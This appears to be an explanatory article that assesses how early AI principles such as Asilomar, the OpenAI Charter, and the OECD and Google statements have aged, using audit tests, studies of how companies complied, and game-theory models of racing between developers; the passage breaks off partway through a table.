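# Which early AI safety principles aged well once large language models arrived

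## The early statements and the AI they were written for

AI principles are short published norms about how people should build or use artificial intelligence, and most carry no penalty for breach. Researchers, companies and governments wrote dozens of them between 2015 and 2019. The two best known are the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference in California in January 2017, and the charter that the research company OpenAI published in April 2018. Both appeared before large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, existed in any form the public would recognise. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text and is then trained further to follow instructions and act as an agent. The Asilomar principles and the OpenAI charter were written for machines that differ a good deal from LLMs, which matters to anyone who still relies on their wording.

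### Five documents

The earliest text is a set of eight tenets from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched in September 2016. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote on DeepMind's behalf that AI needed "new models of open collaboration and accountability". The tenets were posted on the group's website at the launch, according to McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016). The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* commits members only to "seek to ensure" wide benefit and "strive to create" a culture of cooperation, so an outsider would struggle to show that a member had broken a tenet.

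The Asilomar list came a little over three months later. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked on extreme technological risks since 2014, held its Beneficial AI conference from 5 to 8 January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the guests, who included Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei from OpenAI (Amodei now runs its rival Anthropic), Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg from DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Several people who would go on to lead the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, therefore took part in the meeting that produced the principles. The page that carries the text, *Asilomar AI Principles* (FLI, 2017), now shows 5,720 signatures. The organisers wrote in the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (FLI, 2017) that they hoped the principles would serve as "aspirational goals".

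OpenAI wrote the Charter about itself, in the first person. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter has four headings, which are broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. The Asilomar principles usually use "should", and only three of the 23 contain "must", while OpenAI preferred "we commit". The most striking commitment is the stop-and-assist clause, which promises that if a safety-minded project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it.

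Google published its principles under pressure on 7 June 2018. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, traced them to Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees had petitioned against the work in April, and dozens resigned in May. Google set out seven objectives for its AI applications and four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons. It called these "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products.

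Governments wrote the last of the five statements. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019, after a group of more than 50 experts had met four times. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pairs five general principles, on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability, with five recommendations for national policy. G20 leaders drew their own AI principles from it a month later. The Recommendation is non-binding. It had 47 adherents by 2024, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024). It required a report on its relevance within five years. When the Asilomar list came out, Gizmodo pointed out that it had no provision for updating or enforcement.

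### How the Asilomar list came together

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how the institute's staff drafted the Asilomar principles. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They reduced this list to a set of principles by looking for overlaps and for statements they could simplify. Before the conference they surveyed attendees, who suggested improvements and additions, and the staff revised the list heavily.

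At Asilomar, small breakout groups improved the draft principles, added several new ones, and in several cases proposed competing versions of the same principle. All the attendees then rated their support for each version in a final survey. The final list kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported, a threshold that favours uncontroversial wording.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that he signed the principles because they were "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals rather than another competing set. Principle 14, for example, borrows the phrase "benefit and empower as many people as possible" from the first Partnership tenet. The overlap is unsurprising because some of the same people were involved in both efforts. Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, names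 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as a co-chair of the Partnership and Francesca Rossi of IBM as one of its leaders, and both also sat on the scientific committee that organised the Asilomar meeting.

Participants differed in how seriously they took the discussions. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post, describes most of the candidate principles as "generic platitudes" and finds it funny that brilliant people argued over them at lunch. Some participants rolled their eyes, while others took the task very seriously, and a few tables reportedly came close to blows. Some who supported the principles also had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list and told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with principle 19, on not assuming limits to AI, but that it bothered him because he read it as a hint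 that superhuman AI was imminent. He worried more about job losses and terrorists using ordinary AI. Support of 90% therefore shows that people found a principle's wording acceptable, but is weaker evidence that they interpreted it the same way.

FLI sorted the principles under research issues (1 to 5), ethics and values (6 to 18) and longer-term issues (19 to 23). Eight of them bear on races, self-improvement, shared benefit and value alignment:

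| No. | Title | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Race Avoidance | Teams developing AI should actively cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. |
| 10 | Value Alignment | Designers of highly autonomous systems should be able to assure that the systems' goals and behaviour fit human values for as long as they run. |
| 14 | Shared Benefit | AI should help and empower as many people as it can. |
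| 15 | Shared Prosperity | The wealth that AI creates should reach all of humanity. |
| 18 | AI Arms Race | There should be no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. |
| 19 | Capability Caution | Experts disagree, so nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. |
| 22 | Recursive Self-Improvement | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves, in a way that could quickly raise their quality or number, must come under strict safety and control measures. |
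| 23 | Common Good | Developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation. |

### The AI of 2017

The most famous AI at the time of the conference was DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It had learnt partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when they turn out well, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. Go suits this method because each game ends in a clear win or loss, which makes the reward easy to define.

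Image and speech recognition was the other success. The first AI Index, a yearly report on the state of the field, found that both were approaching or had passed human level, according to Stanford News (2017). BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer* (2017) reported that the error rate in labelling images had fallen from 28.5% in 2010 to under 2.5%.

Each of these systems did one thing. The Axios headline *AI can beat humans only one game at a time* was a fair summary that researchers would mostly have accepted. Toby Walsh, who had been at Asilomar, wrote that June in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that much AI research aimed at very specialised tasks, such as playing Go or reading mammograms, rather than general intelligence. When Google introduced its AI principles a year later, its examples were spam filtering, photo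 software and a digital assistant.

Language lagged behind. In a comment for the AI Index (2017), Barbara Grosz of Harvard noted that the report's language section covered parsing, translation and finding answers in a given document, but not dialogue systems or chatbots. Grosz argued that conversation is harder because it depends on the speaker's purposes. In the same report, Horvitz listed a toddler's common sense among the things still out of reach for AI, while Andrew Ng was more hopeful and expected the deep learning that had transformed speech and vision to bring a wave of chatbots. Ng was right, though what followed went well beyond chatbots.

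### The advanced AI they had in mind

The longer-term Asilomar principles were about AI that did not exist yet. Nobody at the conference thought that a better Go program would threaten anyone, and Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, told Gizmodo that no existing system was going to "go rogue". The people who wrote the principles had to imagine the future AI, and they differed in what they imagined and how strongly they believed in it. The session on superintelligence was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", and a workshop panel on recursive self-improvement included "no takeoff" as one of its three options. Still, a common picture comes through in the talks and interviews.

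The early statements were written for a machine that pursues a goal people give it. Anca Dragan of Berkeley, explaining principle 10 to the Future of Life Institute, said that robots would not revolt and would "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do". On this view, the hard part is telling them the right thing. The leading research idea was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's values from what they do. But people's values predict their actions much less well than one would like, an obvious problem that Slate Star Codex noted. A related proposal was to build a machine that knows it understands human values imperfectly. It would have less reason to resist being switched off, since the human switching it off might know better. The technical people thought this was possible, but only after rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up.

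The Asilomar AI Principles assume a highly autonomous AI, and principle 10 uses that term. Francesca Rossi objected at the time. She wanted the principle to cover systems that work closely with people and leave the final decision to a human, which better describes how most people would first use a language model.

The AI that the early statements were written for also improves itself by changing its own workings. Gizmodo described recursive self-improvement as an AI continually improving its own source code, and some of the workshop research matched that description. In *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, Krakovna (2017) listed "robust self-modification" among the field's main challenges, which meant working out how systems can modify themselves and keep their safety properties. One researcher was using formal verification to study how a system can reason about itself. Another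 proposed that a system make small changes to itself and test each one. The same talk also covered learning values from human feedback, where Paul Christiano of OpenAI was looking for ways to use less feedback. This work was the closest on the workshop's agenda to how developers would train language models.

Most researchers expected all this to be far off. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a spring 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers, about a fifth of those contacted. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. The median respondent thought it only 10% likely that AI would become vastly better than humans at everything within two years of that point. They expected the job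 of AI researcher to be automated especially late, with a median date 80 to 124 years ahead, depending on the region where respondents had studied. A second survey in 2019, the year of the OECD principles, produced nearly the same general forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2060 as the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI, against 2058 for the earlier survey. These are averages over people who disagreed widely, and the surveyed researchers did not write the principles (though three of the five people who ran the 2016 survey attended Asilomar). But the forecasts show what a well-informed reader of the time would have taken "longer-term" to mean.

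### What arrived

In June 2017, five months after the conference, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design used in today's language models. OpenAI trained its first GPT model with it in 2018, shortly after issuing the Charter. The training method that grew out of this work has a few stages.

Engineers first pretrain a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on a vast store of web pages, books and program code. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training software then adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. This lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it), which is small when the network gives the true continuation a high probability. The network learns grammar, geography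 and programming because they help it predict the next token, though no one sets them as goals. One network therefore gains many abilities, whereas the engineers of 2017 built a separate system for each.

A network at this stage only continues text, and may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, which trains the network on requests and good answers written by people. Next, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score well with that second model. The score serves as a reward signal, as in the game-playing programs, but it is based on human approval instead of a win or loss.

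OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model with this training, to the public in November 2022. Developers have since added practice on problems that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and have turned the models into agents. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that to write the next command. As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. Agents can take on programming jobs that a skilled person would need a full day to finish, and at the leading developers they write most of the code and do part of the research. They are still far from automating the researchers' whole occupation, which ten years earlier the experts had put roughly a century away.

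The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system referred to "human-defined objectives", which suits a Go program well enough. In November 2023 the member countries removed "human-defined" and added that objectives may be explicit or implicit. The OECD's explanation gave ChatGPT as an example. No programmer writes down the objectives of such a system, which acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. The members also added "content" to the list of outputs, so that the definition would clearly cover generative AI. The OECD's principles held up better. A 2024 review found them still relevant, and ministers then amended them to cover misinformation and deliberate misuse, among other things, without replacing any of the five.

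The norms in a text and its picture of the technology can age at different speeds, and whether anyone followed the norms is largely a separate question. A principle may be right about a danger but wrong about the technology, and the people who signed it may have ignored it. This makes it hard to give a simple answer on whether the Asilomar list or the Charter aged well.

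## How to test whether a principle has aged well

An audit of an old principle can use five separate tests, so that a good result on one does not hide a bad result on another.

| Test | Question | Evidence that counts against the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Did the principle name a problem that later proved real and important? | The problem never arose, or it was minor. |
| Fit | Do the words still pick out the right systems and acts? | Dangerous systems fall outside the wording, or harmless ones fall inside it. |
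| Uptake | Did others copy it into company policy, standards or law? | Later documents leave it out, or borrow only its title. |
| Compliance | Did developers do what it required, whatever their reason? | Developers have a record of breaching it. |
| Retention | Did its authors keep it once keeping it became costly? | They dropped, softened or reinterpreted it under pressure. |

Different readers need different rows of this table, so a single overall mark would not help them. Someone who wants to reuse an old sentence in a new policy mostly needs the row on fit, while someone deciding whether to believe a company's next promise needs the rows on compliance and retention.

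### The procedure

1. Fix the exact wording and its date. Web pages change, and summaries tend to lose the qualifying words.
2. Split the text into clauses. "Teams should cooperate and publish their test results" contains two norms, and a company can keep one while breaking the other.
3. For each clause, write down some acts that it would forbid and some that it would require. If nobody can think of any, record that as a finding.
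4. Apply the five tests to each clause.
5. Under every test, search for evidence against the principle as well as for it.
6. Give a verdict for each test and do not add the verdicts up. "Untested" is a legitimate verdict, since many promises have never met a situation in which keeping them would cost anything.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. A clause that sounds firm may not forbid anything in particular. You can check by having two people read it separately and comparing which acts they think it forbids.

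### Can two readers agree on a breach?

In an example with invented numbers, one clause requires developers to publish their safety test results on the day they release a model, and another requires them to "act responsibly towards society". Two raters, working separately, check the same 20 acts by developers for breaches of the first clause and then of the second. They agree on 17 acts for the publication clause and 11 for the responsibility clause.

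Eleven out of 20 may sound like partial success, but two people tossing coins would agree on about ten. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of acts on which the raters agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave as many "breach" marks as before but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose that for both clauses one rater finds 10 breaches in the 20 acts and the other finds 11. By chance, both would say "breach" with probability 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 and "no breach" with probability 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.7 for the publication clause and (0.55 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.1 for the responsibility clause.

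A clause with a kappa of 0.1 cannot guide anyone. If two careful readers who have all the facts cannot agree on what breaks it, an engineer with a deadline won't be able to apply it, and an accused company can always find a reading on which it behaved well. A kappa of 0.7 shows only that the wording is clear, and a clear clause can still be pointless. With only twenty acts, the standard errors are roughly 0.16 and 0.22, so a real audit would need many more acts before it relied on the exact figures.

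### The White House commitments

Researchers have done something close to this audit on a later set of promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting on them publicly. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

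They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count, so a zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had not published what it did. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

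The two raters agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. They don't report kappa, but if each rater awarded points at about the rate in the final scores (53%), they would agree about half the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.5. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, even though they had already cut the text into small pieces and begun writing criteria for each.

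OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspect the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

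That suspicion points to a common mistake in audits, which is crediting a principle with conduct that had other causes. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but companies advertise their products anyway, and Wang and colleagues attribute this result to market forces. Their scores measure compliance as the table above defines it, whatever the reason. They do not show that the commitments changed anything, since nobody scored the same companies before they signed or scored similar companies that never signed.

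Companies can also get credit for a promise that does not apply to them. The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92.2%, partly because half the companies made no such models and passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%. The commitment to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, had the lowest average, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analytics company, which gets zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed scores. An average that one company can change this much is a poor measure of the industry.

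Vague clauses are harder to test because nothing contradicts them, so they can look like successes. For example, one commitment includes protecting children, and Meta earned the point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers knew this but gave the point because they credited any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct contradicted it. This rule treated every company alike, but an auditor who follows it should report such a clause as "too vague to judge" rather than as kept.

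### Hindsight and famous texts

Two other errors matter more for texts from 2017 and 2018. One is hindsight, because an auditor in 2026 knows that language models arrived and can easily read them into a sentence that somebody wrote with robots in mind. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes checks on AI development and sets the criteria for success before anyone evaluates the checks, so that nobody can adjust the thresholds afterwards to get the result they want. It is too late to do this for the Asilomar principles, but an auditor can still write the lists in step 3 before looking at what companies did, and can compare them with what participants said at the time about the meaning of the words. The interviews that the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 are useful for this.

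The other error is to look only at texts that people remember. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) draws its list of principles from a 2019 review of 84 published frameworks and puts the worldwide total in the hundreds. Most of these are forgotten. The Asilomar list is still famous partly because several people at the meeting went on to run the leading AI companies, which has nothing to do with the quality of its wording. To learn how often principles in general reflect foresight, an audit would need a random sample from the 84, including forgotten ones, because famous texts may not be typical.

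### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, now grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts considered evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026, and gave nine companies a letter grade in each of six areas. The overall score is the average across the areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

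| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.33 |

The reviewers could decide how much each indicator mattered, and not every reviewer graded every area. An expert could therefore give more weight to a serious failure that a checklist would count as one point in thirty. But outsiders can't tell how far the experts agreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C might mean that seven people all thought a company was mediocre, or that they were split between admirers and critics. OpenAI's overall grade is also uncertain, since it is a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the accompanying text.

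The choice of reviewers also matters. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates seriously worried about advanced AI, and the institute has long campaigned on the subject. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them. The complaint is partly fair, because much of what the panel graded is central policy and paperwork, but it does less to explain Mistral's poor results on the safety benchmarks, which test the models themselves.

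The experts graded companies using their own idea of good practice, not the Asilomar principles or the OpenAI Charter. The evidence collected for the index is therefore more useful than the grades for auditing old principles. It includes the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, which bears directly on retention.

### Asilomar principle 19, test by test

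Principle 19 is a good one to try first because it is short and sounds hard to fault. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) printed its wording a month after the conference. The principle opens with a premise, "There being no consensus", followed by an instruction, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

Step 3 gives a short list. The instruction would forbid a developer from skipping a test for a dangerous ability on the grounds that no model could ever have it, and would forbid a government from planning as if AI will never do a certain kind of work. Naming an act that the instruction requires is much harder.

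The principle does very well on foresight. The researchers surveyed in 2016 thought machines would need most of a century or longer to do an AI researcher's job, and anyone who had treated that forecast as a ceiling would now be unprepared. Recent tests show how quickly models can pass apparent limits. When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 working with tools. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar environments that people can work out and solve. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The Future of Life Institute gives a more practical example from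 the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, in some cases for under $50 a run.

These results show that low ceilings would have been a mistake, but not that there is no ceiling. Principle 19 was also quite safe advice to give. If progress had stopped in 2018, it would still have looked sensibly modest, and nobody would have called it wrong. It would have failed the foresight test, though, because underestimating AI would never have become an important problem. Since progress continued, the principle passed.

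The principle applies well to new systems, but it is less clear about which acts it rules out. The words "future AI capabilities" cover a language model as well as a Go program. But the principle doesn't define "strong", and it may also rule out insisting that AI has no upper limit, since, read literally, that is a strong assumption about upper limits too. Dan Weld, who signed the list, thought the principle hinted that superhuman AI was near, so at least one signatory read it as leaning in one direction.

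There is little evidence that anyone adopted principle 19 of the Asilomar principles. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a 2018 resolution, and the resolution text on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan reprints all 23, but copying the whole list is weak evidence that anyone cared about this one. Leading developers now test new models for dangerous abilities instead of assuming that the models lack them. This is better evidence, but no document shows that they got the habit from Asilomar.

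That same testing counts towards compliance, at least for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies also raise money on the promise that their models will keep improving, so they give up nothing by not assuming a low limit on AI capabilities. Companies lower in the rankings are harder to judge. The index's reviewers found that xAI had published no results on whether its models can do AI research, and that Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier models. Either could reflect an assumption that AI will not get that far, but so could a small budget or a different view of which risks matter explain it. Two raters would probably disagree about both companies, so the verdict is that the top three comply and that compliance can't be determined for the rest.

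The wording of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* has not changed since 2017, but the institute has never had to give anything up to keep it, so the unchanged wording doesn't test whether the principles have aged well.

### Do principles change what people do?

The verdicts on principle 19 don't show whether it ever changed anyone's behavior, and the same doubt applies to statements of principles in general. Experiments are the best way to find out, but few exist. One comes from ordinary software development. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, updated its code of ethics in 2018 and describes the code as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions in a study of 63 students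 and 105 professional developers.

The participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it with a link to the rest. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars look cleaner during inspections. For each dilemma, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

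Reading the code made no statistically significant difference to answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, among students or professionals. The result held when the researchers dropped the students who had apparently not looked at the full code. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story was willing to write the cheating software, while some of the other students were. The researchers had not assigned that knowledge at random, so the students who followed the news may have differed in other ways. Still, the difference suggests that a vivid case may influence decisions more than a list of duties.

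Critics of principles can easily overstate what this experiment shows. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 27 percentage points on a dilemma that divided people evenly, and a lower chance after the correction for testing 11 dilemmas. It could have missed smaller effects. In the dilemma about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose one particular action, against 46% of the others, a gap that can't be distinguished from chance in a study of this size. The control group had also been told that ethics mattered at their company, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general reminder. It also relied on answers to a questionnaire, which may not match conduct at work, as McNamara and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite earlier experiments in other fields, several of which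 found fewer unethical choices where a code was present, while others found no effect.

The case that principles do little therefore depends less on experiments than on an argument about institutions. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, point out that AI ethicists modelled their core principles on those of medicine. Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), argued that this does not work, because doctors have a shared duty to the patient, a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can punish them. AI developers had none of these in 2019, and they work for companies with other priorities. Carroll and colleagues cite Mittelstadt's suspicion that some principles were virtue-signalling meant to delay regulation.

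Luke Munn went further in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022). Munn called AI principles meaningless, because people dispute what the terms require; isolated, because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because a breach has no consequences. Munn also thought them harmful, since the money and attention could have gone to something that works. Customers may not punish companies that behave badly, either. When Carroll and colleagues asked 829 people in four countries to choose between imaginary AI systems, the largest group (47%) showed no particular preference for any ethical principle except responsibility.

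Defenders of principles mostly concede that they are poor instructions. In *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), Elizabeth Seger accepted much of the criticism of principles as a starting point from which engineers derive design rules. She thought their main value lay in how they might slowly influence the culture in which people build AI. Björn Lundgren replied to Munn with *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023). Defenders also argue that principles give people a shared vocabulary and something to build later rules on. Hladikova and colleagues review several studies in which guidelines barely changed practice, but still call those documents critical to a shared moral foundation for AI.

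The two camps are partly measuring different things. Munn and Mittelstadt look for compliance and find little, while Seger and Lundgren point to something closer to uptake. An experiment in which people read a code once and immediately answer questions can hardly refute a claim about culture. But claims about culture, like vague principles, are weak because almost any later event can seem to confirm them.

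Researchers can at least count vocabulary. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between 2015 and mid-2025. "Alignment" appeared twice in 2018 and 57 times in 2022. "Safe" and "safety" went from 30 uses in 2018 to 687 in 2024, while "ethics" and related words appeared in only 16 of the articles. These are raw counts, so some of the growth may reflect OpenAI publishing more. Part of the vocabulary spread widely and part hardly at all, but we can't tell from the counts whether any of it changed a decision at OpenAI. Wilfley and colleagues discuss the possibility that such language serves mainly to protect a company's reputation.

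Defenders could make a stronger case by tracing the wording of one rule in a statute or binding standard back to an earlier principle, then identifying a company that changed its conduct because of that rule. The OECD's principles partly meet this test because the G20 has its own version of them, but neither is binding.

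## Cooperation between developers instead of a race

Principle 5 of the Asilomar list, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It contains a prediction that rivalry would push developers to be less careful and something closer to a hope that they could prevent this by cooperating, and either could be right without the other.

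The sentence clearly forbids some acts, such as dropping a safety test because a rival is about to launch, but it is less clear about what it requires. Two companies that swap test methods are cooperating, but arguably so are two companies that send staff to the same forum twice a year. "Safety standards" is the weakest part of the wording, because the industry had no agreed standards for advanced AI in 2017, and a developer that writes its own can lower them and still meet them. The rest of the sentence fits today's companies well enough, since they are "teams developing AI systems".

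### How a race wears down safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already worked out the logic of the prediction in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their model has five parts:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is *c* − *s*.
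3. The team with the most progress wins and builds the AI.
4. The winner's *s* is the probability that all goes well. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

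Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and the leader can't choose a higher level without risking a contest it may lose. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is at least 60%. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

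If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. Here μ is the importance of capability relative to safety, *n* is the number of teams, and *e* is the enmity between them. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. If two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5 know nothing, the formula gives *s* = 1 and there is no disaster. If they know everything, the leader's safety ceiling averages about 0.58 over the possible leads, because the lead is often small and the leader has to give up safety to protect it.

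That seems to conflict with *Principles for the AGI Race*, in which William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, advises anyone in a race to keep checking how close their rivals are. He cites the Manhattan Project, which continued after it had become clear that Germany was not near a bomb. Both can be right, because a developer that discovers it has a big lead can slow down, while one that discovers its lead is small has less room to. Saunders thought public benchmarks showed a fairly close race among the Western companies, which is the bad case. Developers who want to cooperate should probably be more willing to share what they know about safety than how far along they are.

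The model has a single race with one winner and one moment of danger, whereas language model developers release several models a year and can learn from each other's accidents. Repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier, because a company that cheats this year has to deal with the others next year. This incentive is weaker if AI starts to speed up its own development, since a company that expects a decisive lead has little reason to worry about how the others will respond.

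### Two developers near a launch

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows what cooperation would have to change. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to finish testing a model or cut the testing short. Launching first is worth 100. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of launching first, but if only one cuts testing short, that developer launches first nine times in ten. A model with incomplete testing has a 20% chance of causing a serious accident if it launches first. If the accident happens, neither developer gets the 100 and both lose 50. Each cell of the table lists A's average result first.

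| | B finishes testing | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes testing** | 50, 50 | 1, 63 |
| **A cuts testing** | 63, 1 | 30, 30 |

The 63 is 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50). A and B each do better by cutting, no matter what the other does, so both end up with 30 instead of the 50 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios makes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

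Now let the accident cost each company 200 instead of 50, perhaps because courts make them pay for more of the damage.

| | B finishes testing | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes testing** | 50, 50 | −26, 36 |
| **A cuts testing** | 36, −26 | 0, 0 |

A developer no longer gains by cutting testing if its rival finishes testing, but it still gains if its rival cuts testing too. A should finish testing only if it thinks there is more than a 65% chance that B will too. Both developers may still cut testing because each suspects the other will.

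*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then at OpenAI, describes five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to something in the second table.

| Condition | What it means for A |
|---|---|
| High trust | A thinks B will probably finish testing. |
| Shared upside | A does well when both finish (50). |
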